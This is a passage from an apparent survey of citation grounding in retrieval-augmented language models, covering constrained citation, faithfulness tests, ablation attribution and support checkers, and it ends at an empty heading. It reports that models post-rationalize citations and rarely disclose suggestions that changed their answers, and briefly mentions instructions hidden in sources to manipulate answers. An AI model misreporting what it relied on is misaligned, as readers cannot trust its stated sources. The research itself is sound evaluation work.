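*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* compares three strategies for its design, FullCite, in which a document identifier and a copied snippet follow each claim:

- Prompting: the model receives instructions to copy exactly, and nothing enforces them.
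- Constrained decoding: a state machine tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a snippet, and restricts the next token accordingly.
- Repair: the model writes freely, and software replaces an inexact snippet with the most similar text in the named document.

In the last two, the model gets up to three more attempts if it fails to produce a valid citation. If those also fail, the system replies that it cannot answer from the documents.

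FullCite's repair strategy is called "posthoc", which can be confused with post-hoc grounding, where a system searches for sources after the answer is finished. In FullCite, the model instead reads the documents first and writes each citation along with its claim, and the software corrects only the wording of the snippet.

The software measures similarity as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It accepts a replacement that scores at least 0.7. This threshold tolerates small slips, such as "culturally responsive" for "culturally responsible", but can hide a misreading.

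Suppose the model claims that the bridge opened to cars in 1931 and cites the snippet "The Harlow Bridge opened to rail traffic in 1934 and to cars in 1931". The snippet contains the same words as passage A in a different order, so its similarity is 1. The software replaces the snippet with the correct sentence from passage A but leaves the false claim beside it. The original snippet would have shown that the model had confused the years.

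#### Results on three datasets

The tests used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on three sets of questions: ASQA (580 questions, averaging 1.6 documents each), BioASQ (678 biomedical questions, with five documents each), and ExpertQA (1,519 questions, averaging 3.3 documents each). BioASQ comes with marked evidence. For the other two sets, GPT-5.4-mini marked the evidence and the researchers reviewed it, discarding about 850 questions whose documents contained no explicit support.

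The span score measures how closely the cited snippets match the marked evidence, out of 100. The table also includes two earlier approaches, ReClaim and a system that writes an answer and then searches the documents for matching sentences:

| System | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompting | 12.80 | 6.18 | 5.56 |
| Qwen, constrained | 55.11 | 17.35 | 27.23 |
| Qwen, repair | 61.87 | 24.23 | 28.44 |
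| Gemma, prompting | 12.42 | 28.84 | 16.01 |
| Gemma, constrained | 29.99 | 20.76 | 27.34 |
| Gemma, repair | 41.80 | 20.90 | 30.13 |
| ReClaim with Qwen | 58.22 | 43.96 | 33.55 |
| ReClaim with Gemma | 42.16 | 10.31 | 13.12 |
| Answer first, then search | 75.07 | 16.83 | 32.70 |

The large gains for Qwen on ASQA did not carry over fully to the other datasets. On BioASQ, Qwen's span score rose by much less, and its score for citing the right documents fell from 58.08 to 43.37 with constrained decoding and to 49.25 with repair. Gemma's span score on BioASQ fell under both strategies. ReClaim, an earlier approach, had the best span score on every dataset. However, the paper describes ReClaim as writing the claim before the evidence, the reverse of the original design, so the version tested may not be a faithful copy.

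Enforcement seems to have helped mainly by producing more usable citations. Among the snippets that counted as correct on ASQA, Qwen's average word overlap with the marked evidence was almost the same with prompting (80.63) as with constrained decoding (80.32). Repair, however, raised it to 88.46.

#### Failed attempts

All attempts failed for 41.7% of ASQA questions with repair and 56.6% with constrained decoding, leaving those questions without an answer. The failure rates were 3.5% and 5.0% on BioASQ, and about 18% for both strategies on ExpertQA. The researchers suggest that some ASQA documents still lacked explicit evidence.

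How the constrained version works may also contribute. In one example, the system rejects an answer as soon as a word differs from the source and makes the model start again. Strictly restricting the next token would have prevented the wrong word.

These failures make the ASQA gains harder to interpret. If the 56.6% covers both models and each failure scored zero, the average span score with constrained decoding could not exceed 43.4, even with perfect citations everywhere else. The average was 42.6, which under those assumptions would require nearly perfect citations. That is implausible, so the scores probably exclude the failures, and some of the improvement may come from dropping difficult questions.

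#### Where the citations pointed

With prompting, 81.8% of the BioASQ citations went to the first two of the five documents, compared with the 40% an even spread would have given. The share was 83.9% with constrained decoding and 82.3% with repair. Both strategies control the wording of a snippet but don't direct the model to the later documents.

On BioASQ, enforcement raised the citation rate for yes/no questions from 35.6% with prompting to just over 90% with either strategy. But the score for correct yes/no answers fell from 81.77 to 69.47 with repair and 63.88 with constrained decoding. The researchers attribute the higher score under prompting to missing citations, since a correct answer without a source does not meet their goal, but the drop still matters to a user who needs the right answer.

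### Quotations from stronger models

FullCite used small models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 14 models from six developers and found that most of the larger ones can copy quotations almost perfectly when simply instructed to. They asked the models 222 clinical questions based on four medical guidelines and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked the quotations, and a language model judged whether they fully supported the claims. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70.

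For claims that the quotations supported only in part, the judge also searched the rest of the guideline sections that the model had read. The table gives percentages of each model's claims:

| Model | With an exact quotation | Fully supported by quotations | Fully supported after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
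| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

For the strongest models, forcing exact quotations would remove only the last few copying errors. It would not fix the much more common problem of exact quotations that don't fully support their claims. In nearly all of Claude Opus 5's failures of this kind, the quotation supported only part of the claim. In one case, it advised low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation recommended the aspirin without giving a starting time.

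The wider search found full support for most such claims in text that the model had read but not quoted. Claude Opus 5 also wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and long sentences need more evidence. But it scored lower even on sentences of similar length. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues told the models to quote support for every point in a sentence, most of them improved, though a gap remained.

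## Whether the model relied on the source it cites

An answer looks the same whether the model took a claim from the cited passage or from memory. To find out which, researchers have to change the passages and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal computation.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

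1. The system retrieved the cited document.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

The definition requires both support and reliance, and either can be missing. If the model writes "The bridge opened to cars in 1934 [A]" from memory, the citation fails only the third condition, reliance. If the model misreads passage A and writes "1931", it has relied on the passage, but the citation is unfaithful because the passage doesn't support the sentence.

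A causal effect is hard to observe, so the researchers derive two testable consequences. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write a different statement or produce the same one some other way, such as from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the same paper, rank four designs from the highest risk of post-rationalization to the lowest:

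1. Post-hoc grounding, where the model writes without documents and a search then finds sources.
2. A model that reads documents and writes an unmarked answer, after which a separate search attaches sources.
3. Inline citation.
4. A "verifiable" design that could show which documents the model used. The paper's diagram has a question mark where the mechanism would go.

The researchers reached this order by reasoning that an inline marker could reflect what the model used, while a source found afterwards could not. They tested only one model, which they place in the inline group, so it is unknown how much the designs differ.

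### Planting words in another passage

Their experiment tests whether adding irrelevant text to a passage can change which passage the model cites. Suppose the model has written "The Harlow Bridge opened to cars in 1934 [A]". The researchers copy a few words from this answer, such as "cars in 1934", paste them at the end of passage B, after the sentence about the main span, and ask the question again. Passage A is still available and still the better source. If the model now cites passage B for the year, it is probably choosing its citations by matching words.

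Wallat and colleagues ran this test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The planted statements averaged only two to four tokens.

| Passage that received the words | Questions prepared | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
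| Random | 1,344 | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 702 | 57% |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 829 | 55% |

Cohere's prompt has the model predict which documents are relevant before it answers. The model would often rule out a random passage at that stage, which may explain the low rate of 12%.

The paper's abstract says that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't show this. The 57% is the share of tests in which the model cited a passage after words were planted in it, and ordinary passages contain no planted words. The rate also seems to leave out many tests. For random passages, the 12% rate is 116 of 936 tests, and 936 is about 70% of the 1,344 questions prepared. The original statement reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers, so the rates probably count only those cases.

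Command R+ can also attach several sources to one statement, so it may sometimes have cited the altered passage while keeping the original citation. Even a citation that moves is weak evidence about where the first answer came from. The model could have taken the year from passage A and then chosen the citation by matching words, in which case the original citation named the true source even though the method of choosing it was unreliable.

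The prompt also makes Command R+ write its answer first without citations and then again with them. This resembles adding citations to a finished text, so the rates may not apply to models that write each sentence and its citation marker in one pass.

### The reproduction with a control

The original test did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, published in September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan added this control. They define the attributable rate as

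P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with five passages per question. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Software took four consecutive words from the sentence, choosing the run with the most characters, and appended them to another passage. The model could then cite this altered passage only by dropping its citation of the original one.

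In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

The control matters more for some passages than for others:

- **Relevant but uncited passages:** the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the system always picks the most probable token, so it repeats an answer that did not cite the passage.
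- **Random passages:** models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 control runs.
- **Passages cited for something else:** the result depends on what counts. If any citation of the passage counts, the baseline model cited it in 79–90% of tests. But the control rate is 100%, because the researchers chose passages that the answer already cited, so the attributable rate is negative. If only citations for the same claim count, the attributable rate is 10.6–19.7%.

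Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement, so their 55% probably avoids the worst of this problem.

The main results are for relevant but uncited passages. The table gives the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the baseline, and for three search agents that other researchers had trained from it:

| Dataset | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
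|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

RAGTruth uses web pages and has longer answers, while the other three sets use Wikipedia. The researchers could not tell which difference explains RAGTruth's lower rates. The baseline's counts add up to 170 of 1,987 claims, or 8.6%, so the researchers must have weighted the data differently to get their pooled rate of 10.7%.

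The baseline's rate on Natural Questions is 14.0%, while the original experiment found 57%. The control doesn't explain this gap, because the control rate for this kind of passage is zero. The two experiments used different models, citation formats and ways of counting, and any of these could have caused the gap.

Reinforcement learning rewarded the search agents for correct final answers and, in R-Search's case, for steps in its searches, but it did not reward any of them for citing the passage they had used. None of them did reliably better than the baseline, and R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, which is half the baseline's rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, although they had been trained to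 search.

### Post-rationalization or obedience

Khan and Bhuyan point out another possible explanation for their results. The model may have cited the altered passage because the prompt told it to answer using only the numbered passages, and that passage, once altered, contained the words of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies.

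It fits some cases better than others. If the words "opened to cars in 1934" were planted in a passage about the Harlow Bridge, the passage would support the claim, and citing it would be reasonable. The words "Heath Ledger plays the" do not identify his role or the film, so citing the cartoon summary for a claim about either is an error of support, whether or not the model was trying to obey.

The planted words may also change what the model relies on. In the second run, they could make the model more likely to produce the sentence, and the altered passage would then be one of the sentence's causes. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the planted words leave the model's internal process unchanged, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

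van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a document that gave the answer or an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

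Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared there. Copying the internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. The researchers suggest that a process running in parallel with answering may determine whether the model cites.

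The experiment could not show that the two processes are separate, because the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer. The irrelevant documents also seem to have been about other subjects, so the model could have distinguished them from the relevant ones by matching names. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. For the Harlow Bridge, the model would have to distinguish passage A from passage B, since both come from a page about the bridge.

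### Removing the source

Ablation measures reliance more directly, by removing a source and seeing how much less likely the model's sentence becomes. The researchers compute the probability of the original sentence with different passages in the input, so the model does not have to write a new answer.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use two measures. For a statement s, a full set of passages C and cited text E, they are

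drop = log p(s | C) − log p(s | C without E)

hold = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C)

A large drop means that the model needed the cited text to write the statement. A hold near zero or above means that the cited text alone was enough. Adding the two cancels the middle term:

drop + hold = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C without E)

Suppose the model has written "The bridge opened to cars in" and passage A is the citation. With invented probabilities for the next word and natural logarithms, three cases might look like this:

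| Case | All passages | Without A | Only A | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1934", bridge unknown to the model | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.83 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| "1934", bridge known from training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| "1931", bridge unknown to the model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.39 |

The first two sentences are identical, and passage A supports both, but only the first depends on the passage. The third sentence is false, yet it also depends on passage A, because the passage contains the year 1931. Ablation can therefore help a developer find the text that the model misread, whereas a support checker would only show that the passage doesn't support the claim.

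#### ContextCite

Removing one sentence at a time from a long text requires one model run per sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs:

1. Pick a random subset of the source sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
2. Compute the probability p of the model's original statement with only those sentences in the input.
3. Convert the probability to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
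4. Repeat this, often 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fitting method, Lasso, sets most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 source sentences, 32 runs were enough to predict the effect of removing different combinations of them.

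Random subsets also help when two passages state the same fact. Suppose passages A and C both give 1934, and the score from step 3 falls by 4 if both are missing but stays the same if only one is. Removing one passage at a time would give each a score of 0. With random subsets, C is missing in half of the runs where A is missing, so each passage gets a score of about 2.

The researchers tested ContextCite on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the log-probability of the statement fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so developers who use attention to find missing citations should check that it works for their model.

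ContextCite can also help find wrong answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B classified its own statements as correct or incorrect much more accurately when given only the highest-scoring sentences for each statement than when given the whole text. In another test, they hid instructions in the sources to manipulate the answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

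The method still needs many runs for each statement. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a way to learn, once for each model, how to use attention to predict the effects of removal. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses smaller models as stand-ins, though their scores match those of the original model less closely.

#### SelfCite

Chuang and colleagues used ablation to improve the citations themselves. They started with LongCite-8B, the small model trained to cite sentences in long documents. For each statement, the model generated ten sets of citations, and the system kept the set with the highest sum of drop and hold, leaving the statement unchanged. They then trained the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones, so it could write better citations without the extra runs.

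The measure needs a length limit. If a model cited the entire document, the hold would be zero and the drop would usually be large, so a useless citation would score high. The system therefore rejects citations of more than 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence. In training, the selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, and on one dataset the model learned to cite too much until the researchers balanced the lengths.

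GPT-4o judged the results on the benchmark that LongCite had used:

| System | Average citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, as rerun for this study | 73.8 |
| With the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| With training | 77.9 |
| With training and the best of ten | 79.1 |
| ContextCite, 32 runs | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 |

These scores measure whether the citations support the statements. The reward measures reliance, so the gain shows that text which influences a statement also tends to support it. A version that started from ContextCite's scores, with no citations from people or a stronger model, improved from 65.7 to 71.5. Chuang and colleagues do not report whether the trained model's citations match its reliance more closely, though the training makes this likely. Without the best-of-ten step, the finished model again writes its markers as ordinary tokens that nothing tests.

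ContextCite's lower scores don't mean that it measures reliance less well. It may correctly identify a sentence that misled the model, and GPT-4o would mark that citation as wrong. The comparison also applied ContextCite to a different model, one without LongCite's training.

#### What removal can miss

Removing a passage shows what the model would do without it. If the model would have written 1934 from memory anyway, the drop is close to zero, even if it read the date from passage A this time. A small drop doesn't prove that a citation is post-rationalized. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between measured influence and internal reliance in *Did the Model Use That?*.

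A large drop can also be misleading, because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its wording as well as its facts. If a sentence copies the phrase "opened to rail traffic" from passage A, removing the passage could make that wording much less likely, even if the model could have produced the date without it.

Zhou and colleagues used a version of the test that needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models. They removed a piece of information and asked the question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the answer it pointed to and gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. They then checked whether the model had accurately stated what it relied on.

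On questions where the user suggested an answer, eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of them rarely mentioned a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini mentioned 71% of the suggestions that changed its answer, but also 65% of those that did not. The test used user suggestions, so scores for citing retrieved passages could differ.

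Training on the results of removal raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86 on user suggestions, and from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages that argued for a false answer. The trained model still made mistakes in about one in six responses, mostly because it confused agreement with dependence.

### Does selecting first solve the problem?

In select-first generation, the model receives a few chosen spans before it writes each sentence, so those spans are more likely to influence the sentence than a source it cites afterwards. This is an inference from the design, because Slobodkin and colleagues measured support and checking time, not reliance.

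The model can still write a year from memory, regardless of what the span contains. An ablation test could detect this by removing or changing the span after selection and recomputing the probability of the same sentence.

The model's memory, meaning what it learned in training, can also influence which passage it selects. Suppose one retrieved passage gives 1934, another gives 1936, and the model learned 1934 in training. It may select the 1934 span because it matches that memory, then write a sentence that depends entirely on the span. The sentence would pass the ablation test even though memory had determined the year. To detect this, a researcher would have to change the passages before selection. For example, if swapping the two dates made the model select the other passage, memory was probably guiding the choice.

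Selecting evidence before writing therefore probably ties the sentence more closely to the evidence, but it also moves some of the post-rationalization into the selection step. A developer can at least see which spans the model kept and which it left out.

Training can make the selected evidence more accurate without showing what caused the selection. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list its documents, reason from them, and then answer. They rewarded it for listing the right documents, answering correctly, and giving reasoning that was consistent and supported. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several passages, the share of responses judged faithful rose from 58.5% to 83.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. "Faithful" here means consistent and supported, so a model that already knew the answer and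 built a matching chain of reasoning could receive the full reward.

### Whether reliance matters to the reader

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish sources that corroborate an output from sources that contributed to it. They drew this distinction to separate citations from methods that trace an output to a model's training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied it to the documents in a model's input.

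A reader who only wants to verify a claim seems to need only a corroborating source. If the reader trusts passage A, and it gives 1934 as the year the bridge opened to cars, it makes no difference whether the model used it. The AIS test of support applies the same standard, since it covers only what follows from the source. Similarly, a historian can remember a date and look up a reference afterwards, and the reference is no less useful.

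A model's memory can strengthen the evidence for a claim. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's agreement with a user's suggested answer adds independent evidence only if the model would have given that answer without the suggestion. The same reasoning applies to a retrieved passage, as long as the model did not learn the fact from that same page during training.

Wallat and colleagues argue that reliance matters when readers can't easily check a source, as with complex legal or medical documents. If readers know that the model used a document, they can base their trust in the answer on the document's credibility. But a model can rely on a credible document and still misread it, as when it took the false answer of 1931 from passage A.

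Reliance on the cited source matters more when the reader can't see what the model left out. A model that produces the date 1934 from memory may cite a passage that gives 1934 and ignore one that gives 1936. The planting test does not show how often models do this.

Reliance also matters to people who have to correct errors. Worledge and colleagues note that a source that contradicts a false statement does little to explain why the model produced it. They argue that some uses need both sources for checking the output and sources that influenced it. For example, a lawyer drafting a document with a language model needs sources that show the text complies with local law, and may also need to know which earlier documents the model borrowed from.

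Citations could also identify claims that a model drew from memory. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to cite either a retrieved passage or their own knowledge, with a confidence score for the latter. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. It cites a document for the signing in the Netherlands and its own memory, with a confidence of 0.8, for Amsterdam as the capital. A reader can check the place of signing in the document but would have to look elsewhere to verify the capital.

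## Checking that the source supports the sentence

A system can retrieve passage A, select a span from it, quote that span exactly, and still write "The bridge opened to cars in 1931 [A]" when the passage does not support that claim. Each step makes a supported sentence more likely, but none compares the finished sentence with the passage and rejects it if it is unsupported. A separate support checker does this, but its output is also a prediction, so it can remove many unsupported claims but cannot guarantee that none remain.

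### From a sentence to a verdict

Checkers differ in detail, but a full one goes through five steps:

1. Split each sentence into claims. "It opened to trains in 1931 and to cars in 1931" becomes two claims, of which only the second is false.
2. Restore missing context, for example by replacing "it" with "the Harlow Bridge".
3. Pair each claim with the text its sentence cites. If there are several citations, the checker reads them together.
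4. Classify the pair as supported or unsupported. Some checkers also have labels for partial support, contradiction and irrelevance.
5. Act on the verdict: keep the claim, rewrite it, search again or drop it. If too little remains, the system abstains.

One model can do several of these steps in a single call, as in the prompts of *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026).

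Skipping the second step would leave many claims impossible to judge. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had a language model examine each one alone. They discarded about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable, including "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. Restoring context can also introduce errors, since a model that replaces "it" with the wrong bridge gives the checker a claim that isn't in the answer.

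### Small classifiers and language-model judges

Either an entailment classifier or a language-model judge can do the classifying. An entailment classifier is usually a small model, trained on labelled pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted with the claim, the source and instructions.

Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on about 35,000 examples, with judges that each saw nine worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the overall score and the results for two of the harder benchmarks. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements, out of 100. Statements in Hover require facts from several documents to check, and CoverBench includes material such as financial tables.

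| Checker | All statements | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (judge) | 88.7 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (judge) | 86.5 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| ClearCheck 8B (classifier) | 83.8 | 81.0 | 66.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B (classifier) | 81.2 | 74.9 | 59.3 |

The small classifier came much closer to o1 on scientific claims, scoring 89.8 against 93.2, but it was weak at combining evidence. Training ClearCheck partly on 25,200 artificial examples that require several documents made up much of the difference on Hover.

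Researchers who re-examined 344 of the benchmark's 1,749 examples also found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. These changes may favour large language models, because the researchers re-examined only examples where the label differed from at least one such model's answer.

A more expensive judge is not necessarily a better one. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from one long report in which they had planted errors. Only 18.4% of the pairs were supported. The judges' F1 scores for identifying the supported pairs ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and the differences were within statistical noise, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

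Judges with similar F1 scores also differed in the mistakes they made. GPT-5.4-mini, with an F1 of 0.671, rejected 18% of the supported pairs and, based on the published figures, accepted about 14% of the unsupported ones. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.649 but rejected 47% of the supported pairs and accepted only about 2% of the unsupported ones. A legal publisher might prefer GPT-OSS-120B, while the developer of a general search product might prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

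A larger model got fewer verdicts right than a smaller one in a test by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* Language-model judges read fixed evidence on 300 real-world claims and gave each claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, and one with 27 billion from the same family was right on 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

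The researchers then removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. Their checking procedures still reached a decision on 7–14% of the claims. Memorized knowledge may have made some of those decisions correct, but a support checker should reject even a true claim if the cited passage is unrelated to it.

Automated judges can appear to agree with people more closely on ordinary answers. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 93.1% agreement between an automated judge and human annotators, though on only 30 examples. Average accuracy can also hide differences between types of claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers about misleading Japanese social media posts. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question,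 which readers need most, than on supplementary ones.

### Where the 50% figure comes from

Buchmann and Gurevych take their figure of about 50% for the accuracy of support checkers in complex cases from the 2025 version of a study by Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*

Hu and colleagues generated 161,174 examples from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. By deleting or replacing links, they produced evidence that supported an answer only partly, contradicted it or was irrelevant. A checker had to choose between these three labels and full support. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, depending on how the evidence fits together:

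| Checker | One citation | Chain of facts | Facts that share an entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.5 | 45.1 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 74.5 | 49.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 59.1 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 73.0 | 55.9 | 44.9 |

With four labels, 50% is well above the 25% that random guessing would give. A checker that labels a contradicting source irrelevant is marked wrong, even though it would rightly reject the citation. Accuracy on the simpler question of whether the source fully supports the claim would therefore be higher.

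The errors on partial support are more serious, because models often labelled it as full support. No model without special training reached an F1 above 0.52 for this category. Shared keywords also misled the models. In one example, the answer names the soundtrack of a video game, but the evidence identifies only the game's designer. Models often accepted this evidence as support because the game's name appeared in both.

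Models trained on the benchmark did far better, scoring 82–85% on chains of facts. But one of them, Vicuna-13B, scored only 0.38 on 215 hand-labelled examples from ALCE, so the skill carried over poorly to real answers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### What the error rates mean for an answer

Suppose a system has written 100 sentences, 10 of which are unsupported. Its checker catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 90:

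| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Accepted | 2 | 81 | 83 |

More than half of the flagged sentences are sound. The checker is wrong about a smaller share of the supported sentences than of the unsupported ones, but there are nine times as many of them. If u is the unsupported share, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of supported sentences that it wrongly flags, then

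sound share of flagged sentences = f(1 − u) / (cu + f(1 − u))

Suppose a checker flags 80% of unsupported sentences and 10% of supported ones. If 10 of a writer's 100 sentences are unsupported, the checker flags 17, of which 9 (53%) are supported, and accepts 83, of which 2 (2.4%) are unsupported. If a worse writer produces 40 unsupported sentences in 100, the same checker flags 38, of which only 6 are supported, and accepts 62, of which 8 (13%) are unsupported. A checker's error rate is therefore of little use for judging the finished answers unless the reader also knows how often the writer produces unsupported sentences.

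Deleting all 17 flagged sentences would remove 9 good ones along with the 8 bad ones. Having a person review them would save the good ones, but Seo and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes for each disputed example. At that rate, reviewing 17 sentences would take over an hour.

A third option is to have the model rewrite each flagged sentence until the checker accepts it. If every version is unsupported and the checker has an independent 20% chance of accepting each one, the chance that it accepts one within four attempts is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The system therefore needs a limit on attempts and a rule for what happens to the sentence when it reaches that limit.

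### Adding a checker to retrieve-then-generate

#### CaLM

*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called verification and rectification. A large model answers a question from five passages, with citations. A smaller model then answers the same question using only the passages that the large model cited. If the two answers are similar enough, the system accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise it keeps the parts where they agree, adds new passages and has the large model try again, up to four times in total.

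The reasoning is that good citations should be enough for a smaller, weaker model to reach the same answer. Restricting that model to the cited passages is important, because citation precision on QAMPARI's list questions fell from 28.5 to 25.2 when it read all the passages instead.

The gains depended on the task. On ELI5, with Google's text-unicorn as the large model, citation precision rose from 35.4 to 46.3 and recall from 32.1 to 43.6. On ASQA with GPT-3.5 Turbo, correctness rose from 41.9 to 45.0, but citation precision and recall hardly changed. The method uses up to four calls to the large model and three to the small one, instead of a single call.

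CaLM measures similarity by the pairs of neighbouring words that two answers share, which is a weak test of a single fact. Suppose the large model writes "The bridge opened to cars in 1931" and the small one correctly writes "The bridge opened to cars in 1934". Five of the six word pairs match, giving a score of 0.83. That is above the 0.5 threshold used for ASQA, so the system would accept the false answer. If no attempt passes, the system outputs the last one instead of abstaining.

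#### VeriCite

A newer system tests support directly. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, used an entailment classifier called TRUE at two points:

1. The model writes a cited answer from five passages, and the classifier removes every statement that its citations don't support.
2. The model reads each passage separately, decides whether it is useful, and if so answers from that passage alone. The classifier removes unsupported statements here too.
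3. The model merges the surviving statements and their citations into a final answer.

On ASQA, Llama-3-8B reached a citation F1 of 77.7 with this method, compared with 69.5 for ordinary inline citation. Without the classifier, the score fell to 68.9, so all of the gain depended on the classifier. Correctness was almost the same with the classifier (41.63) as without it (41.59).

The real improvement in citation quality may be smaller than measured, because the system filters statements with TRUE, the same model that ALCE uses to score citations. The system therefore removes statements that TRUE would score as unsupported, including some that are supported, and keeps those that TRUE wrongly accepts. On ELI5, citation F1 rose for all five models tested, but each model's answers were less correct than those from the best competing method.

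With five passages, VeriCite makes up to 12 calls to the writing model, in addition to running the classifier. It doesn't check the final merge. VeriCite prompts the model to preserve the meaning of the statements, but the model's input also includes the original passages, and it could add or confuse a detail. A stricter system would run the classifier again on the final text.

#### Rejecting what fails the check

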